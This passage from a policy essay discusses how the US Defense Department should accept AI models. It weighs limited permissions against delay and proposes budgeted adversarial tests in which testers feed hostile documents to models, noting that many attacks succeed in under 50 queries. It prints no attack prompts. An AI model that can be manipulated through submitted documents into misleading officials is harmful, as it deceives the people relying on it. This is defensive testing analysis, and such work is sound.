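Others would accept that the model can be broken, and would limit the damage it could then do. OpenAI's advice to give its browser agent narrow tasks follows this approach, as does Amer and colleagues' preference for controlling actions instead of judging text. DOD also limits its use of the models on GenAI.mil to some extent. Tucker reports that Pentagon and OpenAI officials said they did not want to use them for combat, but an intention stated in an interview is a much weaker limit than permissions enforced by software.

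People who favor waiting can reply that permissions tend to grow. An office that finds its assistant useful will soon want it to send the emails it drafts. Tight permissions also don't protect a contracting officer who believes a false comparison. The argument for accepting a breakable model is therefore good for routine work that someone checks, but poor for summaries nobody has time to compare with the originals.

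Senior DOD officials worry more about delay. In the Department of War's January AI strategy (2026), Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers". He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, said that the department "has historically not deployed AI to its full potential", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

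This worry is reasonable, because staff who can't get a good approved tool may paste their documents into an unapproved one, and a department that waits for certainty will never adopt a tool. The White House has also become somewhat more careful since January. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads two June directives as a turn toward caution, although both call for faster adoption.

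Releasing a new model every month would not stay ahead of attackers unless each one was also harder to break. Many successful attacks in the re-tests took fewer than 50 queries, which an attacker with access to a similar model could send in an afternoon. This conflicts with one part of the strategy, Hegseth's aim to gather feedback from users and push updates "faster than the enemy can adapt".

### Objections to adaptive acceptance tests

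A test with a stated budget doesn't assume that opponents have unlimited resources, but vendors could reasonably object that it gives testers too much feedback. The contracting office's testers could see every reply, while a real supplier would submit one bid and hear nothing. The office could address this by running a second test in which the testers practice on the public model and then submit each document only once. The success rate would probably be lower, and it would be closer to the risk from an outsider. The test with full feedback would still help show what an outsider could achieve with an insider's help.

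Every system might also fail the test, and nearly all would if the budget were large enough and no breaks were allowed. But models differ enormously in how often they fail, as Gray Swan's late 2025 contest showed, so a test can be informative even if no system gets a perfect score. The greater danger is that DOD sets a pass mark no product can reach and then waives it. The Barrier Removal Board could easily waive it, because the current defense act sets no pass mark for resistance to attack. A looser standard that the office would enforce is more useful than a strict one that it would waive for every vendor.

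Approval already takes far longer than the 30-day goal for fielding new models, so there may be time for these tests even though the goal seems to leave none. Courtney puts the usual time for an authorization at three to six months or more. Work on ChatGPT Mil began in February 2026, and in June an OpenAI official expected it to be ready in early July, but DOD released it on August 31. A former defense official told Tucker that while one agency builds the environment for a new model, the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers might get in or the model might get out. Testers could run an adaptive attack on the model at the same time, with little or no added delay.

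The test could even fit within 30 days. Six testers working 40 hours a week would finish the contracting office's 240 hours in one week. They could spend the first week looking for weaknesses, give the vendor the second to fix them, attack the finished product in the third and review the results in the fourth. The office would need to have cleared testers and secret scenarios ready before the model came out.

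A serious weakness might take longer than a week to fix, especially if the vendor had to retrain the model. In the meantime, DOD could release the model for drafting and answering questions, and leave the file feature off until a new round of attacks showed that the fix had worked.
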